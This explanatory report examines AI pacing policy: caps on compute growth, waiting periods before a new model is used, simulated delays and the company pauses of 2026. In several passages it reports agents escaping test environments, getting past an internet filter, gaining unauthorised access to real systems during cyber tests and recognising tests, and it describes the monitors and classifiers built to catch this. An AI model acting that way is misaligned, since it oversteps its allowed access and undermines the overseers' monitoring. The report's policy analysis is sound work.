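If effective compute would grow 13-fold a year without a limit, a fourfold cap on each step slows growth only when the minimum interval is longer than 197 days. The threshold is 99 days for a twofold cap and 66 days for a cap of 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM). If methods improve sixfold a year, which is one of the higher estimates, effective compute grows about 27-fold. Allowing one fourfold step every six months would then make a year's progress take about 14 months.

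The formula gives a long-run average, and a developer could briefly exceed it. Fourfold steps on 1 January, 1 July and the next 1 January would make a 64-fold increase in just over a year. Training time would slow growth if the rule bars the next run until the wait is over. With three months of training and a 90-day wait, a developer could take only about two steps a year, so a fourfold cap would allow roughly 16-fold annual growth instead of 280-fold.

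Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days sets no limit k on the size of each step. A developer growing 13-fold a year could keep up that rate by taking a step of 1.9 times every 90 days. Regulators could extend the period, according to Mynavi News, but any slowing would still have to come from companies losing the new model's help with their research.

### The growth that a limit has to beat

The same limit could have no effect in one year and be severe in another, depending on how fast training compute would grow without it. Epoch AI found that growth for models at the frontier of training compute slowed around 2018 to about 4.2-fold a year (90 per cent confidence interval 3.6 to 4.9). About a third of the growth since then came from longer training runs. Epoch AI thinks runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expected the trend to reach that length around 2027.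 Growth in training compute could therefore slow without any rule, unless companies make up the difference with more chips.

Faster research would instead make the limits more restrictive. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough research note, considers a company whose research halves the compute it needs for the same result every 12 months. If AI tripled the speed of that research, the halving would take four months, and a year would bring an eightfold gain instead of a twofold one. With training compute also growing 4.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow 36-fold a year instead of ninefold. A 16-fold limit would have no effect at the slower pace but would sharply restrict growth at the faster one. This is useful because many supporters of pacing most want to slow automated research.

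The note itself proposes that each company set its own "speed limit." A company would work out how fast it could safely improve its models, for example by checking whether it would still have time to rerun its tests and get outside approval, and would promise not to go faster. Forethought gives no figure for the limit, and a company could break it to avoid falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor.

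How much growth a limit allows depends on which compute it counts as well as on its numbers. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* describes a roughly tenfold increase in the compute used for reasoning training between o1 and o3. If reasoning training made up one per cent of a model's total training compute, a tenfold increase would raise the total by only nine per cent, so it would barely count towards a cap on that total.

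A limit on pretraining alone would also let much of the growth continue. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov studied open-weight reasoning models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75). If this also holds for closed models, freezing perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, especially if a cap made post-training the only way to improve.

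### OpenAI's statements of 2023

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested limiting the growth of compute but named no rate. The Future of Life Institute's letter quoted the suggestion in March 2023. OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The company thought a slower takeoff, meaning a slower climb beyond AGI, would be easier to make safe, and that society might need the extra time to adapt even if alignment didn't require it.

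In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, proposed two ways to coordinate the leading developers. Governments could set up a joint project that many existing projects would join, or developers could agree to limit growth in frontier capability, rather than compute, to "a certain rate per year". A new body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily before any country made them law.

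This proposal gave no number either. A yearly limit on capability growth is harder to specify than one on compute growth, because benchmark indexes are better at ranking models than at measuring how far apart they are. The three also hoped that tracking compute and energy would make the scheme enforceable, though such tracking would miss gains from better methods.

OpenAI's 2026 proposals, including Pachocki's successive limits, rely on safety conditions instead of a yearly growth rate. In September, OpenAI asked governments to set shared "safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, and said that meeting them should take priority over capability growth. A yearly rate lets companies keep growing even if safety work has stalled, but safety conditions don't limit how fast companies grow once they have met them.

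### The 0.2 OOM target

The most precise yearly limit came from outside the companies, in Cleo Nardo's *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (2023). Published on 30 March 2023, days after the call for a six-month pause, it proposed that humanity keep the growth of training runs below 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year from 2020 until 2050. That is a factor of 1.58 a year, or a doubling every 18 months. Jaime Sevilla, who directs Epoch AI, had suggested the number.

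Nardo modeled the target on the Paris climate agreement, which aims to keep warming well below 2°C. A single target can unite people who disagree about policies and reasons, so Nardo left both out of the statement. Elsewhere in the post, Nardo argues that economies need five to ten years to absorb a shock on the scale of ChatGPT, so faster growth would bring little benefit. The target rate also matches the growth of machine learning before AlexNet in 2012. Epoch AI's figure of four- to fivefold growth a year is equivalent to 0.6 to 0.7 OOM a year, about three times as fast as the target. A hundredfold increase takes ten years at the target rate and about three at the recent one.

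The target becomes a ceiling that rises every year:

log₁₀(largest allowed run, in FLOP) = 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)

Nardo based the limit on 2022, when the largest training runs used about 10²⁴ FLOP, so that nobody could get a looser limit by delaying negotiations. The limit would be 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026, about a third of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and wouldn't reach 10²⁶ until 2032.

Using an estimate of 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, Nardo calculated that OpenAI would have had to wait until March 2029 to release it. With Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the date would be mid-2028. At such a low rate, small measurement errors cause long delays. The two auditors in the earlier example, who differed by 0.33 OOM on the size of the step from o1 to o3, would differ by about 20 months on when OpenAI could release o3.

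The target is also much stricter than 58 per cent a year sounds, because Nardo suggested measuring it with an "effective training footprint". A fine-tuned model inherits the footprint of its base model, and a system built from several models has the sum of theirs. Major new methods also raise the footprint, much as they raise effective compute. If regulators counted every gain this way and methods improved threefold a year, developers would have to cut the compute in their largest training runs by almost half each year to stay within the limit.

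One reader's reply to *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* exposed a weakness in the climate comparison. The reader preferred a moratorium until researchers understood AI better, and pointed out that climate targets don't build in a fixed temperature rise every decade. The Paris Agreement sets a maximum temperature rise, while 0.2 OOM a year lets models grow a hundredfold each decade. The target would have acted as a moratorium on models beyond GPT-4 until 2029, but after that it would allow larger models every year, whatever researchers had learned.

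Another reader objected to setting the ceiling below an existing model, because every company except OpenAI would have to accept second-class status until 2029. Someone answered that nuclear non-proliferation had worked despite similar privileges for the first nuclear powers. The first reader replied that those countries had the power to enforce the arrangement, whereas GPT-4 gave OpenAI no such power. That reply seems right, and the problem is worse now that many models exceed the ceiling. Starting again from today's largest training runs would be easier to agree on, but it would reward the delay that Nardo wanted to discourage.

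One reader wanted the limit to rise slightly faster than Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to avoid a growing stock of unused computing power. Others pointed out that a limit that doubles every 18 months already rises faster than that. Another suggestion was to cap the average yearly improvement on a basket of benchmarks, much as economists track inflation with a basket of goods. This would count better methods as well as bigger training runs, but its proposer soon realised that companies could avoid the cap by moving into fields the benchmarks didn't cover.

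### Rolling thresholds

*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, a plan posted on the forum LessWrong, would put every frontier company on one calendar, with separate periods for training and evaluation. Companies would comply because they want to sell in the American market. One full cycle would go as follows:

1. Before 1 January, each company that wants to train a frontier model files a plan with the regulator. It sets out how the company expects the model to behave and what problems would make it halt training.
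2. On 1 January, the regulator raises the maximum size of a training run, and companies start training the models they registered.
3. By 30 June, companies submit their finished models. The regulator treats all of these as having arrived together and handles later ones in order of arrival.
4. From July to December, the regulator tests the models, partly with secret tests. Outsiders, including competitors, may get limited access to look for unsafe behaviour.
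5. On 31 December, the regulator approves the models that behaved as expected and passed. If no model passes, the limit stays where it is until one does.
6. Over the following year, alignment researchers study the approved models and develop new tests. Models two or three generations old no longer need approval.

The calendar removes one reason to rush and skip safety checks, because a company that finishes training in February can't sell its model any earlier than one that finishes in June.

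The plan doesn't specify how often the limit would rise or by how much. Suppose it triples every January. Training compute could then grow threefold a year, somewhat below the recent rate, but effective compute would grow ninefold a year if methods also became three times as efficient each year. If the regulator gave researchers their full year with the approved models before raising the limit again, each cycle would take two years, and training compute could grow only 1.7-fold a year.

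Companies would probably all start training as soon as the limit rose. The author accepts this, and expects the regulator's staff to alternate between designing tests and running them. One reader asked why the limit shouldn't instead rise a little every week or month. Each model would still get a fixed period for training and evaluation, which removes the reason to rush, but companies wouldn't have to move together.

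The author replied that smaller increases could make tests designed for one model more valid for the next. But companies might hurry to launch before a larger model made theirs outdated, and the regulator could no longer compare rival models side by side. Truly fixed periods would remove the first drawback, since a company that trained faster still couldn't launch sooner, but the regulator would still lose the side-by-side comparison.

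Monthly increases would also shrink the step between models less than it might appear. A limit that triples over a year rises by just under 10 per cent a month. But if each model takes a year to go from the start of training to approval, a company starting a run could still use three times the compute of the newest approved model, as it could under the yearly calendar. The step would be smaller only when compared with models that the regulator hasn't finished testing.

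Under either version, a company that discovered a method needing 10 to 100 times less compute could build a far stronger model within the same limit. It might also use that model internally without ever submitting it. The author concedes that the plan doesn't directly regulate new methods and doubts that regulators could reliably recognise them.

Another reader feared that regulators would stop approving anything as models approached superintelligence, because every such model would be at least somewhat dangerous. The plan is meant to prevent this by releasing models automatically after two generations, so that the worst outcome is a delay. But a new generation begins only after the regulator approves a model from the current one, so a regulator that approved nothing would also stop the automatic releases.

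## How long should a developer wait before using or releasing a successor?

A minimum interval slows progress only if it stops work the developer would otherwise do. A wait can delay the training of the next model, the use of a finished model in AI research, or its release to the public. Current proposals focus on use in research, for which Amodei wants a wait of 60 to 90 days. Simulations suggest that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, so its value depends heavily on how well people use the time.

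### What a wait can block

| What the wait blocks | What the time is for | What continues in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Training the next model | Improving security, training data and training methods | Use of existing models, post-training, small experiments |
| Using a finished model for AI research | Studying the model before it can influence its successor | Research with older models |
| Releasing a model to the public | Testing for misuse and building safeguards | All internal use, including AI research |

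If developers wait before training the next model, they can still clean its training data, redesign its reinforcement learning tasks and secure the computers that will hold it. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run, but Mynavi News reports that small-scale research continued during the wait. The company can therefore keep finding better methods, and the run may produce a bigger jump from the previous model when it starts.

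Waiting to use a new model in research targets recursive self-improvement (RSI), because evaluators can study the finished model before it helps build its successor. Waiting to release it mainly protects the public from misuse.

The end of training is an unclear starting point for a waiting period because developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and may keep training after staff have begun to use one. The LessWrong post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) notes that the wait could start with the earliest checkpoint, the final one, or any checkpoint similar enough to the one staff end up using. If it started with the earliest, most of the wait could pass while the model was still too weak to show its faults. If it started with the final one, every small correction would restart the wait, giving developers a reason not to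 make corrections.

Under the rule annawang favours, each checkpoint has its own waiting period, which starts when the developer files the checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact numbers inside the model, so the auditor can later confirm that the checkpoint in use is the one that completed the wait. During the wait, which would be 10 days at first and possibly up to 90 later, staff could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The developer could keep training, but would have to file the improved version separately. With a 30-day wait and weekly filings, the newest usable checkpoint would always be between 30 and 37 days old.

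This rule deliberately lets the developer keep training, because if each filing stopped the work, developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing and better methods would accumulate during the delay. As an emergency exception, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, such as a harmful model already causing damage that the new one could counter.

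### Amodei's 60 to 90 days

Amodei's fourth principle for legislation would initially set the wait at 60 to 90 days for models "with significantly greater capabilities" and let a qualified agency increase it "substantially". He compares the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction under control.

The principle covers only capabilities work, so a company could use the new model for alignment and security research from the first day. It could also sell the model to customers if no other rule prevented it. Amodei's wording doesn't settle whether a rival that bought access could use the model for its own AI research. If the rule bound only the company that made the model, competitors could benefit from the model before that company did. To prevent this, a law would have to cover other frontier developers as well, or keep the model off the market until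 the wait was over.

The word "significantly" creates another gap. A company could make a series of upgrades, each too small to count, and use every one immediately. To prevent this, annawang proposes comparing each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait. Suppose a rise of five points on an agreed scale counts as significant, and the company improves its model by two points a month. No upgrade would qualify when compared with the previous month's version, but the third would qualify when compared with the last model that waited, because the total gain would be six points.

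### Anthropic's 14 days

For the first 14 days after training, Anthropic's voluntary rule bars the use of a model that advances the frontier in capability research. The company can still use the model for security and safety work during that time if it has judged the model safe for internal use, according to Mynavi News. That work is hard to separate from capability research, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic makes the distinction itself and that nobody outside the company is due to log which jobs use the new model.

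Only Anthropic can lengthen the wait. The Straits Times reports that the company may do so over time, and Amodei calls the current version an experiment.

The choice between a 14-day wait and a 60- to 90-day wait matters more because Anthropic now finishes new models so quickly. It finished two unreleased models between August and October. A 14-day wait on the first would probably have ended before the second was ready, but a 90-day wait would still have been running, so Anthropic could have used neither for capability research and would have had to rely on an older model.

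The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait almost worthless. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50 when the driver ought to stop. After seeing the figures, he wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude models will follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits would then add up to 84 days of delay, and only if all capability research stopped during each one.

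His objection is persuasive if the aim is to gain a lot of time. It matters less if the aim is to find out whether a company can keep a new model away from its own researchers. Nobody has demonstrated that a company can do this, and a longer wait would also require it.

### What the simulations found

Gould and Bostock simulated waiting periods with the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, which projects how fast AI will improve as it takes over more of the research that improves it. In their simulations, a 60-day wait before each new model could start helping with research delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

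Each resulting delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies again to every new model, but much shorter than the sum of the waits because staff keep working with the previous model.

A simplified formula shows how much a company loses in one generation, provided that building the next model takes longer than the wait:

delay = wait × (1 − 1/s)

Here s is the speed of research with the new model relative to the old one. If the new model makes research 25 per cent faster, s is 1.25 and a 60-day wait delays research by 12 days, because staff using the old model take 60 days to do work that would take 48 with the new one. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the same wait causes a 30-day delay. Ten generations with a 12-day delay each would add up to 120 days. The AI Futures Project's model is more complicated than this, but the delay is modest for the same reason.

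The formula also suggests that a wait slows research more when AI is improving faster. Using a two-month-old model makes little difference when models change little in two months, but the same lag would leave researchers much further behind if AI were improving several times faster. Much of the extra time would therefore come late, when the available models most resemble the dangerous ones that researchers want to understand, so four months then could be more useful than four months now.

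Lifland published the AI Futures Project's own estimates the day before. They cover two earlier milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
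| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Each day of waiting delays the automation of AI research by about a day, the automation of white-collar work by roughly two, and superintelligence by slightly more than two. Later milestones are delayed more because more generations, each with its own wait, come before them. The two sets of results are consistent, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling.

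Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not gain the extra year or two he has spoken of. The comparison is a little unfair, since he was speaking in September about pacing in general and treats 60 to 90 days as a starting point. But the result shows that an agency would have to extend the wait a lot to gain that much time.

It is uncertain how much a longer wait would delay superintelligence, because longer waits seem to have diminishing returns. The 60-day wait is 4.3 times as long as the 14-day one but causes only 3.4 times the delay. If that pattern continued, delaying superintelligence by a year would take a wait of about seven months. This estimate extrapolates from only two results, but it is roughly similar to the nine-month lag that the AI Futures Project has suggested elsewhere.

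### The assumptions behind the estimates

The AI Futures Project assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Lifland calls these assumptions generous, and neither is likely to hold. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay names no bill, sponsor or committee for the speed limit, and his wording would exempt small improvements. A later start would reduce the delay because the rule would affect fewer generations, and exempting small improvements would reduce it because companies could put most of their progress to use without waiting.

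The estimates also depend on how much each new model speeds up research. If the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic is really closer to 1.3 times than two, waiting periods would delay progress less than the simulations suggest, but the runaway loop they are meant to slow would also be weaker. The burden of a waiting period therefore partly adjusts to the need for it, since waiting would hold companies back little if AI turns out to be poor at research.

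Shortages of other resources could weaken the effect too. Research needs both good ideas for experiments and the computing power to run them. If a company is short of chips, a slightly better AI researcher may not produce results much faster, so going without it for two months would do little harm. Companies could also adapt, for example by spending the wait on work that doesn't need the newest model and saving the rest until it is available. The simulations provide little information about that kind of planning.

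Lifland stresses that the estimates are medians from wide distributions and very uncertain. He also expects that a wait of 60 to 90 days alone would slow an intelligence explosion by much less than the AI Futures Project wants. That seems fair, because the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but they would have to be wrong by much more for a 60-day wait to add the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

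These figures don't measure how much safer waiting would make AI. A simulation can estimate when a milestone will arrive, but not whether researchers will find a fault in the meantime or be able to fix it.

### Waiting before public release

Developers already wait a long time before some releases, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 and Anthropic with Mythos. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back. Anthropic has since held back some newer models until it improves its misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests. Outsiders could in principle check whether that wait serves its purpose.

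Holding a model back from customers doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out, because the company can keep using it to build the next one. Outsiders may also get access anyway. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. A wait before release is a sensible protection against misuse by customers, but it does almost nothing about recursive self-improvement.

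Governments have nevertheless concentrated on release. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, August 2026) describes a White House plan to vet frontier models before companies release them widely, and a proposal by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body that would test frontier models from the whole industry. Siegler thought such arrangements would in effect slow companies down, though at the time any pauses were ad hoc and no formal agreement existed.

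How long vetting delays a release depends on its deadline and on what happens when the deadline passes. If the company may go ahead after, say, 30 days without an objection, the delay is predictable, but an understaffed reviewer could let a dangerous model through by running out of time. If the company must wait for approval, a slow reviewer could block a harmless model for months. Companies will prefer the fixed deadline, while safety campaigners will prefer to require approval.

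Laws already in force mostly set deadlines for paperwork. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model, so a company can release both on the same day. The EU's AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or once the developer knows it will. The developer doesn't have to wait for approval before releasing the model.

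China comes closer to a review before release. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment and registration for public services that could influence public opinion. Its 2022 rules on algorithms give officials 30 working days, or about six weeks, to register a service after receiving complete documents, though companies may need far longer to prepare them. The 2023 measures don't apply to systems that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public in China, so they also don't cover research on the next model.

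### What evaluators need to do in the time

A fixed wait gives people time to do useful work but doesn't require them to do any. If a rule only counted days, a company could comply by keeping a new model from its researchers for 90 days without testing it. Amodei's other principles would partly prevent this, because they require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. But unless the law required companies to finish that work before the wait ended, they could start using the model before anyone had the results.

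Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allows 30 days to analyse a riskier model in internal use, so the 14-day wait could end more than two weeks before the analysis is due. Matching the two periods would be an easy improvement.

One way to set the length is to add the time the necessary tests take to the time needed to act on their results. METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic would fit inside a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. METR was assessing a whole company's rate of progress, so tests of a single model might be quicker, particularly if embedded evaluators already knew the company's systems. Many automated tests would fit into 14 days, but a test that ends on the last day of the wait leaves no time to retrain the model and test it again.

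Some faults also take time to appear. annawang expects more capable models to develop problems that short tests miss, especially when many copies work together, a task runs for a long time, or a model carries memories between tasks. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents, and testing one agent for an afternoon would probably not have revealed it. If an agent will work on a task for a month, evaluators who want to watch the whole task need at least a month, however many chips they have. This is a good reason for waits to grow as models improve.

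### Who can extend the wait

If evaluators find a serious fault on day 89 of a 90-day wait, someone needs the power to extend the wait. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the waiting period, but his wording leaves open whether it could do so for one suspicious model or only for every company. Lengthening the wait for every company would punish them all for one company's fault and would probably take too long. His principles on testing and capability thresholds would address this by letting the government block a particular model, if officials could act before the wait ended.

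American merger law offers a tested design. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then usually wait 30 days. If officials request more information, the wait lasts until 30 days after the companies supply it. Most mergers go through on time, and a company that withholds documents prolongs its own wait. An AI rule could similarly set a 60-day wait and extend it until the developer has answered the evaluators' questions and given them time to run further tests.

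Mergers are an imperfect comparison, because merger officials can draw on decades of case law about what makes a merger harmful, while there is no agreed way to judge whether a frontier model is safe. A regulator might keep extending the wait because it was unsure the model was safe, or never extend it because it couldn't prove its case in court. The law would have to specify how much evidence an extension requires. Requiring little evidence seems reasonable for a short extension, since the company loses a few weeks' use of one model and can keep working with its others. Blocking the model indefinitely would require stronger evidence.

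Anthropic has also promoted a much narrower power to halt models. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress in October 2026, six weeks before Amodei's essay. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Evaluators who had found a model deceiving them, but couldn't yet show that it would cause harm on that scale, would probably fail that test. Amodei's November principles would set a lower threshold, since they refer to an "unacceptable risk to the public".

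Amodei would let states go further than federal law, so even if Congress settled on 60 days, a state might require a longer wait or make the wait easier to extend.

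## What happens when a pause depends on meeting a safety condition?

Under a conditional pause, somebody has to decide when the safety work is done. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused work in 2026, each company made that decision itself.

A conditional pause has four parts. The trigger is the event that starts it, such as a model failing a test or attacking an outside company. The action is what must stop, from a single training run to all use of a model. The condition for resuming is what the developer must achieve first, and the judge decides whether it has done so.

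### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required. If a model was going to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment until they were. Anthropic itself would judge whether a model was going to reach a level and whether the safeguards were ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, quotes the company's later description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

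The promise had an exception from the start. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, made the exception much broader by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection.

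Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. In it, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide measures, it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

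- If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

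Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind. That is probably the most dangerous situation, and also a likely one, since Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. PC Gamer reports that Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

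The company had also found the trigger hard to apply. Anthropic explains that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials could have helped, but they took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. A single company might also be unable to put some safeguards in place. Anthropic cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that protecting a model from the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

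The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because it might then have to pause.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the change because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also feared that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They thought a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, while a report that admitted high risk but justified release would attract much less attention. They came to accept the change partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and preferred honesty to a promise it would not keep. They still thought the company could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

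Competition is a good reason for a company not to promise an unconditional pause, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should be the only judge of whether it has a significant lead or whether its rivals are careful.

### Pausing together

A pause that covered every leading developer would remove most of the worry about rivals. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed one in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023):

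1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, meaning that it has such a capability, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work too.
4. Researchers study the capability, and developers put safeguards in place. Work resumes only when they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure enforces it. In the next, developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. In the third, one auditor tests the models of several developers, all of which agree to pause if any model fails. In the strongest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

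The scheme weakens a developer's reason to hide a failed test, because its rivals would have to stop as well. But competitors that agree to pause together may break antitrust law, which Alaga and Schuett consider a major obstacle. A legal requirement would largely avoid that problem, since companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal with each other. Pachocki's 2026 proposal is similar, except that developers would pause at a perplexity limit and resume when monitoring reached a milestone.

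Something like the third step happened informally in July 2026. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic examined its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Both companies then separately paused some work, and each set its own conditions for resuming.

### The pauses of 2026

The table lists the main pauses and delays in development at the two companies. Neither company needed anyone else's approval to resume.

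| Developer and judge | What stopped | Trigger | Condition for resuming | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to the tasks used in reinforcement learning | Staff could not check new tasks fast enough | New approval for every repaired task | Ended after about a month |
| OpenAI, July to August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The attack on Hugging Face, then signs that Astra had critical cyber abilities | More secure research systems and wider monitoring | Ended after two weeks |
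| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | New safety and security requirements, and more evidence of alignment | Restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for unreleased models | Unauthorised access during cyber tests | Real-time monitoring, plus manual review of some tasks | Mostly resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Agents getting around internet restrictions | Confidence in additional safeguards | Unclear whether it has ended |
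| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of the next model | None; a precaution | Enough progress on security and alignment | At least six weeks, extendable |

OpenAI's first step after the Hugging Face attack was broader than the two-week training pause. It stopped frontier models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes the monitoring it added. Software now examines the model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't rule out a breach within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI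 estimated that this monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

OpenAI said in that post that its largest run would stay on hold while smaller runs provided "more evidence of alignment". It restarted the run ten days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the restart to new safety and security requirements for training, but neither post gives a score or other standard that the alignment evidence had to meet.

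The published results for Astra were encouraging. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Astra never tried to break into surrounding systems, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56 per cent of runs. But Astra often recognises tests, and the restarted run was for future versions of the model, which might behave differently.

About three weeks after the restart, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work with its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Either way, OpenAI had resumed large-scale training before its safeguards could reliably keep agents off the internet.

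Anthropic's April freeze had the clearest condition for resuming. According to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it was creating reinforcement learning tasks faster than it could check them, and some training runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. Staff found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks and reinstated each flawed task only after it was repaired and approved again, so they could check the condition task by task. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

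The August pause of higher-risk tasks gave Anthropic time to add a classifier that detects attempts to escape a training environment. The company resumed most of this work by the end of the month and kept some tasks on hold for manual review or a better classifier. Earlier in the year, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set criteria for each team to meet before returning. Most teams had met them by early summer.

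The pretraining delay is the hardest to check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. There is some indirect evidence, because Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus of 26 October that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month to protect its models from theft. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so even this critic believes the company moved something.

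### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce a safety case before large training runs could continue. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, usually to support a decision to deploy a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also covers development decisions, including those about training and fine-tuning.

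A developer could pause a training run at agreed points, test the latest checkpoint and argue that the next stage would be safe. It might argue that the model is too weak to escape its test environment, that monitoring would catch an escape in time, or that the model shows no tendency to attempt one. A judge would then accept the argument or keep the run on hold.

Making a pause depend on a safety condition means that uncertainty counts against the developer. Under a capability threshold, a developer can usually continue until tests show that the model is dangerous, whereas a safety case requirement makes it stop until it can show that continuing is safe. Anthropic's biology results, which showed neither high nor low risk, would not clearly have triggered a pause under a threshold, but a strict reviewer could have stopped training under a safety case requirement.

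A pause that depends on a safety condition could last for years if nobody knew how to argue convincingly that the condition had been met. The developer would also have to extrapolate, because its argument would be about a stronger model than the one it had tested. Short stages between tests would reduce this extrapolation, as small steps between models do.

Anthropic's version 3.0 also replaces fixed lists of future safeguards with a requirement for strong arguments, but only as a recommendation for the industry. The company thinks outside bodies should ideally decide which developers have to make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

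### Can a developer bind itself?

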